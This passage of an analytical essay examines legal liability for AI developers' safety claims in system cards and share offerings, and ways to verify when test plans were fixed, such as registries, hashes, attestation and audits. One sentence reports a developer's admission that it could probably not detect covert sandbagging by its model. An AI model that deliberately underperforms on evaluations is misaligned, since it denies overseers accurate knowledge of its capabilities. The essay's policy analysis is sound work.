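Whether a system card is labeled science or advertising may also matter less than it seems. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC has long applied it to privacy policies, which people don't generally read as advertisements. Florida's statute defines trade or commerce to include "providing, offering, or distributing" a service as well as advertising it. A company that repeats a sentence from its card in a launch post or a sales presentation would find it very hard to argue that the sentence is pure science.

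A system card probably contains both research and commercial speech. A table of scores with its methods looks like research, while an executive summary that tells customers the model is safe to use looks like a sales claim. No court has yet decided how to classify the statements in a system card, so a developer would be rash to assume that any part of it is outside the FTC's authority.

### Safety claims in share offerings

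Investors now receive some of these claims too. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner compared this prospectus with the system card for Mythos 5.2. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was also preparing its first public share offering in June, when several states subpoenaed it over the safety of its users.

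A statement in an offering document has legal consequences that it may not have in a system card. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of registered shares can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving intent to deceive. Congress later gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, but not for those made in initial public offerings. The protection would otherwise cover statements like Anthropic's about "what we expect from future models."

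Most safety claims are judgements, and securities law has a rule for judgements much like the FTC's. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in an offering document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. On the Court's reasoning, investors might well have a case if Model M's developer told them it believes the model gives novices no meaningful help, but didn't mention that it had never tested the model with novices.

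But investors could recover only their financial losses, and only if the claim mattered to the share price. Securities law also gives companies a reason to warn of risks, because it is hard to sue over a risk that was disclosed. That may be part of why Anthropic's prospectus was less reassuring than its system card. If so, anyone assessing a company's safety claims should read both.

### Does liability make developers say less?

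A developer can reduce the risk of making a misleading statement by disclosing less. Anthropic chose to include the UK AI Security Institute's unflattering findings about Mythos 5 in its card, and OpenAI volunteered that it could probably not catch covert sandbagging by Astra. SB 53 requires neither level of detail. If such passages attract lawsuits, developers may publish only the legal minimum in their next cards, and outsiders would know less than they do now.

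Florida's complaint gives this objection some force. OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 was accurate and useful to readers, and three years later a state quoted it as evidence against the company. In finance, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* that companies told investors less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But Skinner (1994) found in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* that companies often announced poor earnings early, partly, he argued, to avoid being sued for hiding them. Liability can thus discourage reassurance and encourage warnings, if courts punish misleading reassurances and not accurate warnings.

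Some of the omissions caused by legal risk would be welcome. If a developer deletes "Model M does not raise a novice's success" because it has run no trial, readers lose nothing they could safely use. The developer can still publish the score of 82 out of 200, which carries almost no legal risk if the record is accurate. Under SB 53, a large developer also can't respond to legal risk by publishing nothing about its catastrophic risk assessments. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith is meant to protect careful developers who turn out to be wrong.

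These replies work for reassuring claims but much less well for admissions. The remedy for admissions is to limit how opponents can use them. US pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to NASA's confidential safety scheme can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal. Legislators could similarly stop courts from treating a prompt disclosure in a system card as proof of fault, while letting them use it for other purposes. The protection would have to exclude a company that disclosed a danger and then did nothing about it, which is what Florida alleges. Without some such rule, a company that finds a fault nobody asked about is safest fixing it quietly.

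### Ways to prove the date and the evidence

Investigators with subpoenas can reconstruct what a developer knew, but they usually start after something has gone wrong. Ordinary readers need easier ways to check when a developer settled on its claim and what evidence it had.

SB 53 makes checking a little easier. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it left out and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two. But these rules cover only text removed from the document. Model M's raw answers, or the minutes of a meeting about its threshold, may never have been in any draft. The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. Legislators removed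 contractors from that protection, which could exclude the outside red-teamers whom companies hire.

The simplest independent check on dates is a public registry. Model M's developer would post its plan in March, and anyone could compare it with the card in June. If the registry lists every plan under the developer's name, readers can also see which plans led to no published result. But registries depend on enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 clinical trials whose results US law required to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, and found that 41% had results posted on time and 64% had results posted at all. A useful plan may also describe the steps that a weapon-maker finds hard, so the developer would have to register the threshold and the decision rule openly and keep the test items elsewhere.

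The developer can avoid this problem by publishing a hash of the plan. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the developer publishes the string in March and keeps the plan secret until June, anyone can then hash the plan and confirm that it hasn't changed since March. The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. If the plan includes dangerous material, the developer should hash each part separately and then hash the list of hashes. It can then reveal the threshold and the scoring rule while keeping the test items secret, and readers can still verify the parts they see.

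A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Model M's developer could publish hashes of 20 plans with thresholds from 50% to 69%, wait for the score, and reveal only the plan that suited the result. To detect this, readers would need a complete, numbered list of the developer's hashes, which amounts to a registry with sealed entries.

A developer can also keep its plan confidential by depositing it with a government institute, where officials with the right clearance can read all of it. They can confirm its date, see any rival versions, and challenge the threshold before the test. California already has a small version of this. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and the state exempts those summaries from public records requests. The public, however, sees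 only what an institute chooses to announce, and an institute that depends on companies for voluntary access to their models may be reluctant to criticise them.

With third-party attestation, an outside expert examines the evidence and signs a statement that the developer prints in its card. This is the first method on the list that assesses the quality of the evidence. Suppose biologists regrade a random 30 of Model M's 200 answers and find no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that at most 17 of the 200 grades are wrong. Even if all 17 were correct answers marked wrong, Model M would have scored 99, still under the pass mark of 106. The biologists can do this check without making any of the questions public. But the attestation covers only what they examined, so it wouldn't show whether the elicitation was thorough or whether the developer had already run the test nine times. Readers need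 to know the scope, who paid, and whether the developer could edit the statement.

An audit goes further because the auditor decides what to look at. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors get deep, secure access to developers' private information and state how much confidence their work supports. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Accountants similarly distinguish a review from a full audit, which justifies much more trust even when it covers the same accounts. Stating the level would let readers tell a two-week visit from a year of continuous monitoring, since a company could otherwise call either one an audit.

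| Method | What it proves about the date | What it proves about the evidence | Hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | When the developer fixed the plan, and how many plans it lodged | Nothing | Must stay out of the public entry |
| Hashed file | That the file existed by then, but not that it was the only one | Nothing | Stays with the developer |
| Deposit with a government institute | When officials received the plan | Only what officials examine | Officials can read it in confidence |
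| Third-party attestation | Only what the expert was asked to confirm | That an expert examined a stated part of it | The expert reads it and publishes a conclusion |
| Audit with a stated assurance level | Whether internal records bear out the developer's account | How well the evidence supports the claim, to a stated level of confidence | The auditor reads it under secure access |

The stronger methods are slower and cost more. A hash takes seconds, but a serious audit could take longer than the few weeks between some releases, unless the auditor already works inside the company. Auditors also have conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and an AI auditor that depends on contracts from three or four developers would face the same temptation. Illinois is due to begin audits in 2028. California's legislators considered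 a 2030 start but dropped it.

Model M's developer wouldn't have to wait for that. In March it could enter the hash of its plan in a public registry and give the full text to an institute. In April outside biologists could release the sealed items, watch the test and check the grades. This would cost little compared with the $2.6 million human trial, and the records would establish that the developer chose its threshold before testing, used one plan and graded the answers fairly. They would support the sentence "Model M scored 41%, below the threshold we set in March". An auditor who asked for the file supporting the sentence about novices would find no study of novices in it.
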